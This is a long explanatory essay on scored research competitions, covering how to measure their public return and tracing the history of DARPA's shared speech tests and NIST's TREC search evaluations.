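# Scored research competitions such as CASP and ImageNet: how they direct research, and what they return to public funders

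## What a scored research competition is and how its return can be measured

In a scored research competition, many teams work on the same task with the same data, and an organiser ranks them by the same measure. American defence agencies took up the practice for speech recognition in the 1980s. It later spread to text search, protein structure and image recognition, and universities, companies and governments now run hundreds of contests a year. Public funders pay for some of the best-known ones. Whether the results justify the spending depends on how much a competition changes what researchers do and how valuable those changes are.

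### One competition from start to finish

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that ran from March to August 2017 and used data from a study of American families who had a child around the year 2000. Every team received the same file, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. Interviewers had also collected data at age fifteen, but nobody outside the study had seen them. The organisers chose six outcomes from the age-fifteen data, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and released the answers for half of the families. Teams built their models from this half, called the training set. The organisers withheld the answers for the other half, called the test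 set, and used them only for scoring.

Teams uploaded predictions for the families whose answers they could not see. A website scored each upload by mean squared error, which is the gap between prediction and truth, squared and then averaged over families. One part of the test set fed a running ranking that teams could watch as they worked. The rest stayed sealed until the end. For the final results the organisers converted the error into a more readable number:

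R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the team's prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training set. Perfect predictions score 1, and a team that predicts ȳ for every family scores 0. Of the 160 teams that made valid submissions, the best scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A plain regression on four variables chosen by an expert in the field did almost as well.

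A metric is the rule that turns a submission into a number, and a leaderboard is the public ranking of submissions by their scores. A benchmark is a task, a dataset and a metric that anyone can use at any time to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a program must read as 0 to 9. Current methods get about 99.87 percent right, and researchers regard it as solved. A competition differs from a benchmark mainly in having an end. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) contrasts the competition's limited period and single ranking with the benchmark's open-ended table of results. In the common task method, a funder runs a whole research programme through shared data, a shared metric and regular scored evaluations.

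The word "competition" has no settled meaning. *Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024) uses it only for contests decided by a panel of judges, and calls scored contests "challenges". *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written from the contest platform Kaggle, requires a competition to have an objective scoring function, a time limit and parallel attempts by independent teams. "Scored competition" means the same thing under either usage.

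A blind prediction is one made before anyone, or anyone outside the measuring laboratory, knows the answer. The sealed Fragile Families data met that standard, and CASP, the protein structure experiment that began in 1994, depends entirely on it. An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises to whoever first or best meets a stated goal.

With an ordinary research grant, the funder picks a team on the strength of a proposal, pays before the work starts, and usually lets the team choose both its data and how it measures success. With a benchmark, the team no longer chooses the measure. In a scored competition, it also gives up control of the scoring and the date, and its results appear on a leaderboard beside its rivals'. Blind prediction stops teams from adjusting a method until it reproduces a known answer. With an inducement prize, the sponsor pays only for success, and the losing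 teams bear the cost of their own attempts.

A test score is useful because it estimates the average error a method would make on new cases, which nobody can observe directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for this inference: the test data are independent of the models, the cases are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The first condition is the most fragile. It fails through contamination, when test examples or close copies appear in a model's training data. Adaptive reuse, or choosing new methods based on earlier scores on the same test set, weakens it more gradually. Organisers guard against adaptive reuse by limiting the feedback teams get. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* describes a 2022 contest on predicting gene activity from DNA sequence. Teams could submit up to 20 sets of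 predictions a week, but the leaderboard used only 13 percent of the test data. The organisers saved the rest for the final ranking.

### Four ways to direct research

A competition can steer a field by making progress visible, making the field easier to enter, exposing methods that fail, and attracting effort through status or money.

Visible progress matters most to funders, who without an agreed test have little to go on except each team's account of its own advance. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings tend to carry over from one dataset to another, but absolute scores do not. A funder therefore learns more reliably which method is better than how good any of them is.

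Competitions make it easier for researchers to start on a problem because the organisers supply the data. Preparing a dataset for a fair comparison is slow and costly, and *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (2024) says one attraction of a contest is that the organisers do it once for everybody. The Fragile Families teams received data from some fifteen years of interviews, and 457 people from a variety of fields and career stages applied to take part. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) reports the same effect in the modelling of atoms and materials, where benchmarks lowered entry barriers and visibly improved accuracy.

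Competitions differ most from the ordinary scientific literature in how much can be learned from failure. If one team had failed to predict evictions, it would have proved little, since a better team might have succeeded. When 160 teams fail on the same data, one team's lack of skill can't explain it. Salganik and colleagues also found that the entries were closer to one another than to the true outcomes, and that elaborate machine-learning methods predicted little better than four well-chosen variables. But a competition exposes bad methods only if the test itself is sound. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest on detecting alien radio signals in which the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could work out the answers without analysing any signal.

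*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) lists cash, co-authorship of the resulting paper, recognition and sometimes a job offer as inducements to take part. Regular rounds also help, because people reserve time for them. Recruitment can still be difficult. *Putting computational models of immunity to the test* reports that 10 of the 50 researchers invited to predict responses to whooping cough vaccination initially agreed, while others pleaded lack of time. Those who do enter have usually put something else aside, which may or may not be worthwhile. According to the *strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, it stops being worthwhile when researchers treat the benchmark as the goal rather than as a measuring tool.

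### The argument for public money

One laboratory can use a shared test set without leaving less for others, and once the data are public the owner cannot easily charge for them. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis* (Link and Scott, 2012) uses a slightly weaker label, "quasi-public", for measurement and test methods in general. Firms gain enough from such methods to pay for some of them. But the methods have economic value only when they are used widely and uniformly, and by then most of the benefit has gone to others. Link and Scott wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, whose role rests partly on this reasoning.

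*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies the argument to AI benchmarks in mathematical form. Let V be the value to society of a valid benchmark. Society does best by investing in the benchmark's validity until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to V. A private producer captures only a fraction α of V, so it stops sooner, when one more dollar adds one dollar to αV. If, for illustration, V rises with the square root of spending, a firm that captures a third of V will spend a ninth of the ideal amount. The proof assumes that α is below one, so it shows that private producers invest too little, but not by how much.

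Private sponsors also run contests. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens note that many contests on Onward, a platform run by the oil company Shell, address specific business problems and that the winning solutions generally stay private, which fits the theory. The case for public money is therefore strongest for the data, the metric and the scoring, which everyone can reuse, and weaker for the prize money. It holds only where industry is underinvesting, so Link and Scott advise NIST to establish this before stepping in.

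### Putting a number on the return

Any estimate of return needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. Link and Scott describe two ways to construct one. The traditional method, which the economist Zvi Griliches pioneered in 1958, compares the world after the innovation with the older technology and credits the investment with the whole improvement. Their own method assumes that firms would have tried to produce a substitute without the public investment. It counts as benefits the money those firms would have spent, plus any loss because the substitute was worse. If industry would have built a nearly identical test set anyway, the traditional method can give a very high return for a public programme that only saved some firms the expense.

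Costs usually come early and benefits late, so analysts discount: they shrink each future sum by a yearly rate r to express it in today's money. With Bₜ and Cₜ for the benefits and costs in year t, the standard measures are:

- Net present value: the sum over all years of (Bₜ − Cₜ)/(1 + r)ᵗ.
- Benefit-cost ratio: the discounted value of the benefits divided by the discounted value of the costs.
- Internal rate of return: the value of r at which net present value is exactly zero.

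Tassey (2003), in *Methods for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Government R&D*, gives the example of a $30,000 investment that brings in $40,000 a year later. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the $40,000 is worth $36,364 today, so the net present value is $6,364. The benefit-cost ratio is 1.21 and the internal rate of return is 33 percent. Tassey recommends reporting all three. Net present value measures the size of the gain, and the benefit-cost ratio measures the benefit per dollar invested. The internal rate of return can be calculated without choosing a discount rate, but it favours projects that pay off quickly.

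Research rarely pays off in a year. If the same $40,000 arrives after ten years, the internal rate of return drops to 2.9 percent, and whether the project is worth funding depends on the discount rate. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) sets a base rate of 7 percent above inflation for public investment in the United States. A 2023 revision replaced that text until the office's director revoked the revision, as recorded in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). At 7 percent, the delayed $40,000 is worth about $20,300 today, which is less than the project cost.

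### Whose return, and whose credit

The *return to society* counts gains and losses to everyone, and OMB makes it the basis for judging programmes that affect private citizens. Under its rules, prize money does not count as a benefit to the extent that it only moves from taxpayers to a winner, and neither do the indirect jobs and spending that the programme generates. Costs include the value of every resource in its most productive alternative use, so the months that 160 teams spend on a contest count even though the funder does not pay for them.

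An agency may care more about the *return to its mission*, meaning whether the programme achieved what the agency set out to do. Link and Scott treat this separately, as a matter of effectiveness. A defence agency could get the speech recogniser it wanted at a cost greater than the economic benefit, or it could miss its target and unintentionally enrich a civilian industry.

The *return to the treasury* is narrower still, counting only extra tax revenue and lower government costs. It can be small even when the social return is large, because most of the gain stays with firms and consumers. OMB allows a lower discount rate for internal investments of this kind, based on what the government pays to borrow. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) lists rates from 1.1 to 2.0 percent after inflation. At the ten-year rate of 1.6 percent, a $40,000 budget saving ten years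 away is worth about $34,100 today, enough to justify a $30,000 project that it would not justify at 7 percent.

A high estimated return on research as a whole does not show what any one programme returns. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied postwar changes in the research budgets of five major federal agencies and, in the December 2025 version, estimated the implied return on nondefence research at 140 to 210 percent. Competitions are a small part of that spending, and their return could be far above the average or below zero. The Federation of American Scientists' *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* still lists basic questions the field has not answered, including what research investment produces, for whom, how soon and compared with what alternative.

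Crediting a single programme with a later breakthrough is harder still, because breakthroughs have many causes. The protein-structure program AlphaFold needed CASP's tests, but also public archives of known structures, advances in machine learning elsewhere and its owner's money. If each of these was necessary, the entire benefit could be credited to each, and the total credited would be several times the actual benefit. Tassey therefore asks for two calculations, one for the total impact of a technology and another for the part attributable to the government's project.

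The size of that part often depends on timing. For example, a discovery worth $100 million a year for ever would have a present value of about $1.4 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. If a competition brought forward by two years a discovery that would have come anyway, its contribution is the value of those two years, roughly $180 million. Nobody can observe when the discovery would have come without the competition, so analysts mostly ask the people who used the technology what they would have done without it. There may be few people to ask. One of the 17 NIST studies that Link and Scott reviewed had seven respondents, who were all the American manufacturers taking part in the programme. None of the 17 gave formal confidence intervals. Most left out benefits they could not quantify, so their estimates were probably too low, but they left out different things. Some counted gains at one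 stage of the supply chain and others at three, which is why Link and Scott warn against simply comparing benefit-cost ratios across studies.

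## 1966–1992: American defence funding moves to shared speech tests

The common task method developed in speech recognition, after American funders lost confidence in research on computers and language. By the mid-1960s the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation for about a decade, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice on what to do next.

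### Pierce's criticisms

The academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee accepted two grounds for public support of research. The work could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or could clearly promise early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The members decided that the sponsors had mostly been paying for practical results, so they looked at how much translation the government needed. They found no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in a familiar field in 200 hours or less.

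The committee also judged that skilled people translated much better than machines. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee did not recommend spending more on machine translation research. Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding of the field for about twenty years.

Pierce still supported some research on computers and language. In a statement that accompanied the report, he proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres. He argued that the work had to be done on a large scale because small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

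Speech recognition also had impressive small-scale demonstrations. A slide history from the engineering society IEEE (2021) includes Audrey, a six-foot rack of vacuum tubes that Bell Labs built in 1952. Audrey recognised spoken digits from one trained speaker with 97 percent accuracy. At that rate, it would get a whole seven-digit telephone number right only about 81 percent of the time (0.97 to the seventh power). Shoebox, a machine that recognised 16 words, went on show at the 1962 world's fair in Seattle.

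In 1969 Pierce attacked the field in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Furui (2015) summarises the argument. People hear only a small part of what others say and fill in the rest from memory, so on a noisy train a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A general speech recogniser would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which no machine was close to having. Pierce also complained that researchers had spent a great deal of money without gaining any basic, clear and certain knowledge. In Pierce's view they were having experiences rather than doing experiments, and the work was a deception. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years. An agreed test could answer the complaint that researchers were learning nothing, though it could not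 make speech easier to recognise.

### A programme that met its target and ended

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell nevertheless recommended a new attempt, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded several teams under the name Speech Understanding Research. According to KubeDojo's web history *The DARPA SUR Program*, a system had to handle about 1,000 words with less than 10 percent semantic error by 1976. A semantic error was an interpretation that would have led the machine to take the wrong action, so a misheard word did not count as an error if the machine would still have taken the right one. The speakers would be cooperative, have a General American accent, sit in a quiet room and keep to an artificial syntax that limited the sentences they could say.

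Newell's group had wanted systems to draw on many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) describes two Carnegie Mellon University systems that tried to do this. In Hearsay, separate modules specialised in different kinds of knowledge and exchanged messages. Harpy combined everything in one large network and searched for the path that best matched the sound. Following every path would have taken far too long, so at each moment Harpy kept only the most promising ones. This technique, called beam search, became standard and remained so for decades.

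Harpy met the target in 1976, but DARPA did not fund a successor programme. The terms of the target may explain why, since a military user would have needed a quiet room and had to learn an artificial grammar before giving the machine an order. DARPA had also set a numerical goal without a common test. The teams built systems for different tasks with different grammars, and a tighter grammar makes recognition easier, so nobody could tell from their final scores whose method was better.

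In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne, Church (2017) blames Pierce's criticisms for the "funding winter" that Wayne ended. This is at best a partial explanation, because DARPA started its programme two years after Pierce's letter and ended it only after one of its teams had succeeded.

### The return of DARPA money

Church's tribute credits Wayne with restarting speech and language funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, an idea Church calls "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Records from those years also name others. Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held that February, names Commander Allen Sears as manager of the speech programme. Sears told the researchers that cooperation was the essence of the programme, and that they should adopt one another's successful techniques instead of duplicating them. Fred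 Jelinek of IBM, a guest reviewer, warned that they would find it hard to accept methods invented elsewhere. At the end of the meeting, Sears put David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) in charge of evaluation and data collection.

Accounts differ on when the method began. A European study posted by CNR (2022), Italy's national research council, dates it to 1984. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, dated it to 1987 in a talk to the AAAS (2011), the American science association. The later date matches DARPA's first benchmark tests of continuous speech, in March 1987.

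Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) describes a settled system of two programmes, one for spoken language and one for written text, which both relied on objective performance tests. DARPA was paying ten groups to work on speech. AT&T took part in the tests without DARPA money, which suggests that the company thought the comparison was worth the effort.

### The test of June 1988

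*Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) documents one round of testing in detail. That round used Resource Management, a collection of recordings of people reading out queries and commands.

1. Texas Instruments had recorded the speakers. Their sentences came from a set of 2,800 that the research company BBN had written, with 991 distinct words.
2. In May 1988, DARPA researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers for systems meant to understand anyone. They excluded everyone whose voice would be in the test.
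3. Pallett's staff chose 300 test sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers, that earlier tests had not used. They held back other recordings for future rounds.
4. The bureau sent the test material and a scoring program to the teams. Each team ran its system at least twice, changing nothing else between runs. In one run any word could follow any other. In the other, a grammar listed the permitted pairs of words, which left the system about as much uncertainty as a choice among 60 equally likely words.
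5. The teams put their output into a standard spelling. In an earlier test BBN's system had produced "San Diego" as two words where the answer key had one, which complicated the scoring.
6. The scoring program compared the output with the correct text. Teams reported the errors for each speaker along with their processing times, and gave the bureau their raw output for further analysis.

The teams ran the scoring program themselves, so the safeguards were weaker than in the Fragile Families Challenge, where the organisers kept the answers. A team could have cheated, but it would have risked the bureau or a rival failing to reproduce its result.

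Pallett acknowledged other flaws in the test. The staff had taken blocks of consecutive sentences instead of choosing at random, although people tend to read more carefully at the start of a recording session than later. In October 1987 they had also reused 40 sentences to show progress, most or all of which BBN's system had got wrong in March. This made the test harder than a random sample, and nobody carried out the planned analysis.

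### Word error rate

The main measure was the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with the correct text, called the reference, and counts three kinds of mistake. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. With S, D and I for these counts and N for the number of words in the reference:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

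Suppose a speaker asks "what is the speed of the nearest ship" and the system returns "what is speed of the near east ship".

| Reference | what | is | the | speed | of | the | nearest | – | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | what | is | – | speed | of | the | near | east | ship |
| Error | | | deletion | | | | substitution | insertion | |

The reference has eight words and the output has three errors, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. Six of the eight words, or 75 percent, are correct. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the inserted word counts as an error but is not one of the eight.

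Insertions can push the error rate above 100 percent. Pallett gives figures typical of the best October 1987 results with a grammar: 2.5 percent substitutions, 2.5 percent insertions and 1.5 percent deletions, a total of 6.5 percent. For the worst results without a grammar, the figures were 78, 75 and 1.5 percent, a total of 154.5 percent. Much of the systems' apparent accuracy thus came from the grammar, which specified in advance which words could follow which.

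The alignment introduces its own bias because the program looks for the match between the two texts with the lowest total penalty for errors, and sometimes matches words by chance. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, simulated a very poor system whose true deletion rate was 26.9 percent, and the program reported 0.16 percent. For a good system the bias was under a tenth of a percentage point, so the measure was most reliable for the systems DARPA cared about most.

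Unlike semantic error, word error rate does not depend on meaning. Missing "the" counts as much as missing "not", and Pallett notes that dropped instances of "the" made up a large share of the best systems' errors. But a program could calculate the score in the same way for every team, without a judge having to decide what the speaker had wanted.

As scores improved, DARPA's managers moved to harder material. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an article about NIST's tests, covers the series into the 1990s. From about 1992, the speakers read from newspaper and newswire text. In a 1995 trial on a radio business programme, the best system's error rate was 27 percent. By 1998, the best rate on radio and television news was 13.5 percent. The later speech was unscripted in places and had music and noise behind it, so the rise from 6.5 percent in 1987 to 27 percent in 1995 does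 not mean that the technology got worse. The scores track progress only within a task or between similar tasks. They are also a poor measure of how close machines were to people. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as human listeners, even on clearly recorded read speech.

The contest for accuracy did not count processing time. In 1998 the most accurate system took about 2,000 times the length of a recording to process it. Systems limited to ten times the recording's length did only slightly worse, with a best error rate of 16.1 percent. Huang, Baker and Reddy make a similar point about Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the dictation software whose development Baker led. They say its main distinction was simpler algorithms that gave a better balance of cost and performance on an ordinary desktop computer,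 rather than a lower error rate.

### Why its supporters think it worked

In the AAAS talk, Liberman described the common task method as an attempt to guard against fraud. Honest researchers also needed protection from fooling themselves. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". A team that picks its own examples can unintentionally pick those its system handles well. Pallett's staff prevented this by choosing the sentences themselves.

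Shared tests also let researchers learn from one another's results. If two teams use different speakers and grammars, neither can tell whether the other's idea is worth copying. When they share data and a scoring method, the team with the lower score has a reason to find out what the other did. DARPA's teams had to explain their methods when they presented their scores. Liberman came to think that the most important effects of shared tests were faster communication and lower barriers to entry, rather than fraud prevention.

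The third part of the explanation is that small gains accumulated. According to a reader's notes on Church's tribute, Liberman said that because the scoring program was automatic and public, teams could run it whenever they liked, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Error rates then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year, mostly through many minor improvements. The broadcast figures loosely fit this pattern. The error rate halved between 1995 and 1998, a fall of about 21 percent a year, although the two tests used different programmes.

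Hourly testing has to use practice data because the official test material comes out only once a round. Many of the gains are also too small for one official test to confirm. If the 300 sentences of June 1988 averaged eight words each, the test had about 2,400 words, and a system with a 6.5 percent error rate would make around 156 errors. Luck alone could easily change that by a dozen, while cutting errors by 1 percent would remove only one or two. NIST later added tests of statistical significance, and in 1998 they showed no reliable difference between IBM's winning system and those of a French laboratory and Cambridge University.

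### What some researchers miss

Not everyone who worked in the field before the tests became general remembers the change as progress. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Senior researchers recalled a small community funded by what one called "patient money", DARPA grants that required no deliverables or statement of work. They showed their systems in toy demonstrations, and colleagues judged the results by eye.

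One interviewee blamed Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, for the end of this arrangement. This person said that earlier grants had paid for crazy ideas that "just might be a breakthrough", but that under Tether the message was "show me the metrics". Some other interviewees regretted the loss of support for ideas that did not score well immediately, and cited neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011.

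The interviewees disagreed sharply about this. Many welcomed benchmarks, and one said that comparing results had "really brought people together to exchange ideas". Others thought measurement had helped the field drop poorly performing methods that people liked for their elegance. The informality that gave researchers freedom had also left Pierce unable to tell which work was a real experiment.

The interviewees mostly placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but DARPA was running regular speech tests by 1987 and tests of text-processing systems by 1989. According to Church and Hestness, few papers in the wider field had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, and nearly all did ten years later. This helps to explain the gap, since many researchers would have encountered formal evaluation long after the speech teams did. Not all of DARPA's earlier funding had been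 open-ended, either, as the speech programme of 1971 had a numerical target and a deadline. Gururaja and colleagues chose their interviewees partly through recommendations from other interviewees. Their interviews are useful for learning what people valued, but this selection method makes them a poor measure of how many good ideas went unfunded.

Church and Hestness still prefer evaluation to arguments won by the highest-paid person, but they worry about "mindless metrics" and about papers that report a better number without explaining why it is better. Church helped found a forum for data-driven work in 1993, hoping only for "a seat at the table", but by 2019 such work had left little room for other approaches.

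### No comparison case

Error rates fell after DARPA adopted common tests, but much else changed in the same years. Huang, Baker and Reddy consider statistical machine learning, supported by more computing power and data, the most important cause of progress. Researchers had begun to model speech statistically by the mid-1970s, before the common tests existed, so the tests may have contributed more to the spread of the winning approach than to its discovery. The effect of the tests is also hard to separate from that of the shared recordings, which were part of DARPA's programme but could have helped researchers even if nobody had published a ranking. Liberman and Wayne, in an article summarised by the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, credit clear numerical goals and strong multiyear funding alongside the common task method.

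Isolating the effect of the tests would require a similar group of researchers with the same money, data and computers but no common evaluation. Europe adopted comparative evaluation later than the United States, but it is an imperfect comparison because its laboratories had different funding and could read the American results. By 1998, they were also taking part in the American tests and nearly winning them.

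It is also unclear what DARPA would have done without the tests. Church and Hestness maintain that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. If they are right, little or no research would have happened without the tests, so the tests deserve credit for most of what the money produced. If DARPA would have funded the same teams anyway, the tests deserve credit only for the difference they made to the teams' work. The interviewees who miss patient money have the second case in mind, which is partly why they judge the method so differently from Church.

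DARPA's new machine translation programme revived a field that Pierce's committee had shut down. Doddington (1992) presented the programme with evaluation as a key part from the start, and pointed to the "perceived successes" of common data and objective tests in speech. In the same year, another DARPA text programme gave rise to TREC.

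## 1992–2010: The Text REtrieval Conference and a measured public return

DARPA started its text programme, TIPSTER, in 1989 to improve software that finds and summarises documents. The programme's director, Charles Wayne, asked Donna Harman of NIST to develop a way to test that software. Her work became the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly scored competition in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that meet a person's need. TREC and the contest behind the AES encryption standard are among the few scored competitions whose economic return anyone has estimated. Rowe, Wood and colleagues estimated in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010) that TREC brought American researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for every dollar spent.

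### Search methods that nobody had tested at scale

The basic experiment was much older than TREC. In 1957 Cyril Cleverdon of the Cranfield College of Aeronautics in Britain began comparing four ways of indexing technical papers, using 400 queries written by outside experts. Cleverdon scored the results with two measures that the field still uses:

Recall = relevant documents retrieved / all relevant documents in the collection

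Precision = relevant documents retrieved / all documents retrieved

A system can usually improve its recall by returning more documents, but this tends to lower its precision. The four systems performed about equally well, with recall between 74 and 82 percent, which surprised most people.

From 1961 Gerard Salton, first at Harvard and later at Cornell, built a series of programs called SMART. They automatically indexed every word of each document, accepted queries in ordinary English and ranked the documents by likely relevance. Modern search engines work in broadly this way, but the companies that sold searches of large databases in the 1970s and 1980s mostly did not use these methods. In the late 1980s Salton lobbied managers at one such company, DIALOG, to adopt some of SMART's techniques. The managers were reluctant because nobody had evaluated the techniques on a large collection, so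 they could not tell whether better results would justify the cost of installation.

They had a point. The largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. A few academics had access to more, such as a group at the University of Massachusetts that worked with legal texts from the publisher Westlaw, but the data were private, so nobody else could check the results. Research groups also evaluated their systems in different ways, so readers often could not tell which of two published methods was better.

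Larger collections were hard to build because recall depends on the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, and somebody has to find them. At one document a minute, a person would need 12,500 hours, or about six working years, to check 750,000 documents against a single query. In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones of Cambridge and Keith van Rijsbergen of Glasgow proposed a large shared collection, but they never found funding for it. They planned to reduce the reading with a shortcut called pooling, in which several different systems would search the collection and people would read only the documents that those systems ranked highest.

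Harman finished a collection of about 750,000 documents for TIPSTER in 1991. Rowe and colleagues call this an increase of more than 80-fold, but their figures give about 62-fold. The collection included newspaper and newswire articles, computer magazines, government notices and abstracts of energy research. DARPA paid for the rights to the private material. Harman then proposed opening the collection to outside researchers and holding a workshop to compare their systems. Wayne later said in an interview for the study that another agency or a private company was unlikely to have seen this wider use.

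### How a round worked

Twenty-five organisations took part in the first TREC in 1992. There were two tasks. In the ad hoc task, systems answered new queries from a fixed collection, much as a library user would. In the routing task the queries stayed the same and the documents were new, as they are for an analyst who monitors a news feed. Later rounds followed a regular timetable:

1. In November researchers proposed tasks, which TREC calls tracks, for the following year. A committee chose among them in December.
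2. Around March the participants received the documents. They could prepare their systems with queries and answers from earlier rounds.
3. In May or June they received the new queries. They had six to eight weeks to return a ranked list of documents for each one, which left little time to change their systems.
4. For each query, the organisers combined the top documents from all the lists, typically the first 100 from each, into one pool.
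5. Assessors read the pooled documents and judged which were relevant. For many tracks NIST hired former intelligence analysts.
6. The organisers scored the lists in the autumn, and in November the participants met at NIST in Maryland to discuss the results. The queries, judgements and papers became public some months later.

With 25 systems and 100 documents from each, assessors had to read at most 2,500 documents per query, and fewer where the lists overlapped. The competitors therefore helped to produce the answer key, which introduced a bias. If no system ranked a relevant document highly, nobody read it and the scoring treated it as irrelevant, so a later method that found it would lose marks. This would happen less often with more varied entrants.

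Many tracks used a metric called mean average precision, which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top. For one query with R relevant documents:

Average precision = (1/R) × the sum of the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears

Suppose a query has four relevant documents, and a system places three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6. The missing document counts as 0, so average precision is (1 + 0.667 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or about 0.54. The system's mean average precision is the mean of these scores over all queries.

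NIST asked participants not to advertise themselves as the best at TREC, although researchers still respected a good result. The workshop gave unusual attention to failures. A representative of one fairly large search company told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had kept the company from pursuing several lines of research that others had already found unpromising.

### What happened to search

The best evidence of technical progress comes from Cornell, where Chris Buckley, Amit Singhal and Mandar Mitra ran successive versions of the SMART search system on the original 1992 test collection, so changes in test difficulty could not affect the comparison. SMART's ad hoc results improved by an average of 20 to 25 percent a year, enough to more than double a score over the four years from the first round to the fifth. At that rate, a search that once put three useful documents in the top ten would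 now put about six there. Most other systems also improved significantly.

Some of the gain probably came from teams adjusting to the new collection. The first teams had less than a year to adapt their software to a collection about 60 times larger than they were used to. Rowe and colleagues describe the second round, in 1993, as the first true baseline. By the time of the comparison, the researchers had also worked with the 1992 material for years. Still, doubling is a large improvement, and before TREC nobody could have demonstrated such an improvement on a collection of realistic size.

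TREC also influenced what people worked on. The number of participating organisations rose to 117 in 2005 before falling to 56 in 2008, and new tracks attracted entrants quickly. A track on answering questions directly, instead of listing documents, started with 20 groups in 1999 and had 36 two years later. A genomics track drew 29 groups in its first year and 41 in its third. Some tracks proved more useful than others. In the 2010 survey, 77 percent of American respondents who had used the ad hoc track considered it very important for their research, compared with 16 percent of those who had used the spam track.

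Some of the research reached companies indirectly. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, an assistant professor at Berkeley, asked the economist Hal Varian to suggest someone who knew about information retrieval. Varian suggested a colleague, who pointed Brewer to a formula that William Cooper had published at TREC. Brewer used it as the basis for Inktomi, an early web search engine.

Varian, who later became Google's chief economist, is the best-known person to vouch for TREC's value. Varian (2008) wrote in the post *Why data matters* that progress in search had slowed considerably by the late 1980s and that TREC's data "revitalized research on information retrieval". In his account, progress then slowed again until the web supplied a new kind of data, the links between pages. Varian was explaining why Google stored its users' searches, so a history in which new data drive progress suited his purpose.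 But the post also describes TREC's limits, which Google had no obvious reason to invent.

### Asking researchers what TREC was worth

In 2008, NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's economic effects from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues compared what had happened with a scenario in which no one created such a programme. They conceded that another American or foreign agency might eventually have created one, but found no evidence that anyone was working on one in the early 1990s.

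Rowe and colleagues had hoped to measure cost savings directly, as earlier NIST studies had done, but in background interviews researchers struggled to work out what they would have spent without TREC. Many, particularly in companies, said they would have chosen different research. The team instead used contingent valuation, a method from environmental economics in which people state how much they value something that has no market price, such as clean air.

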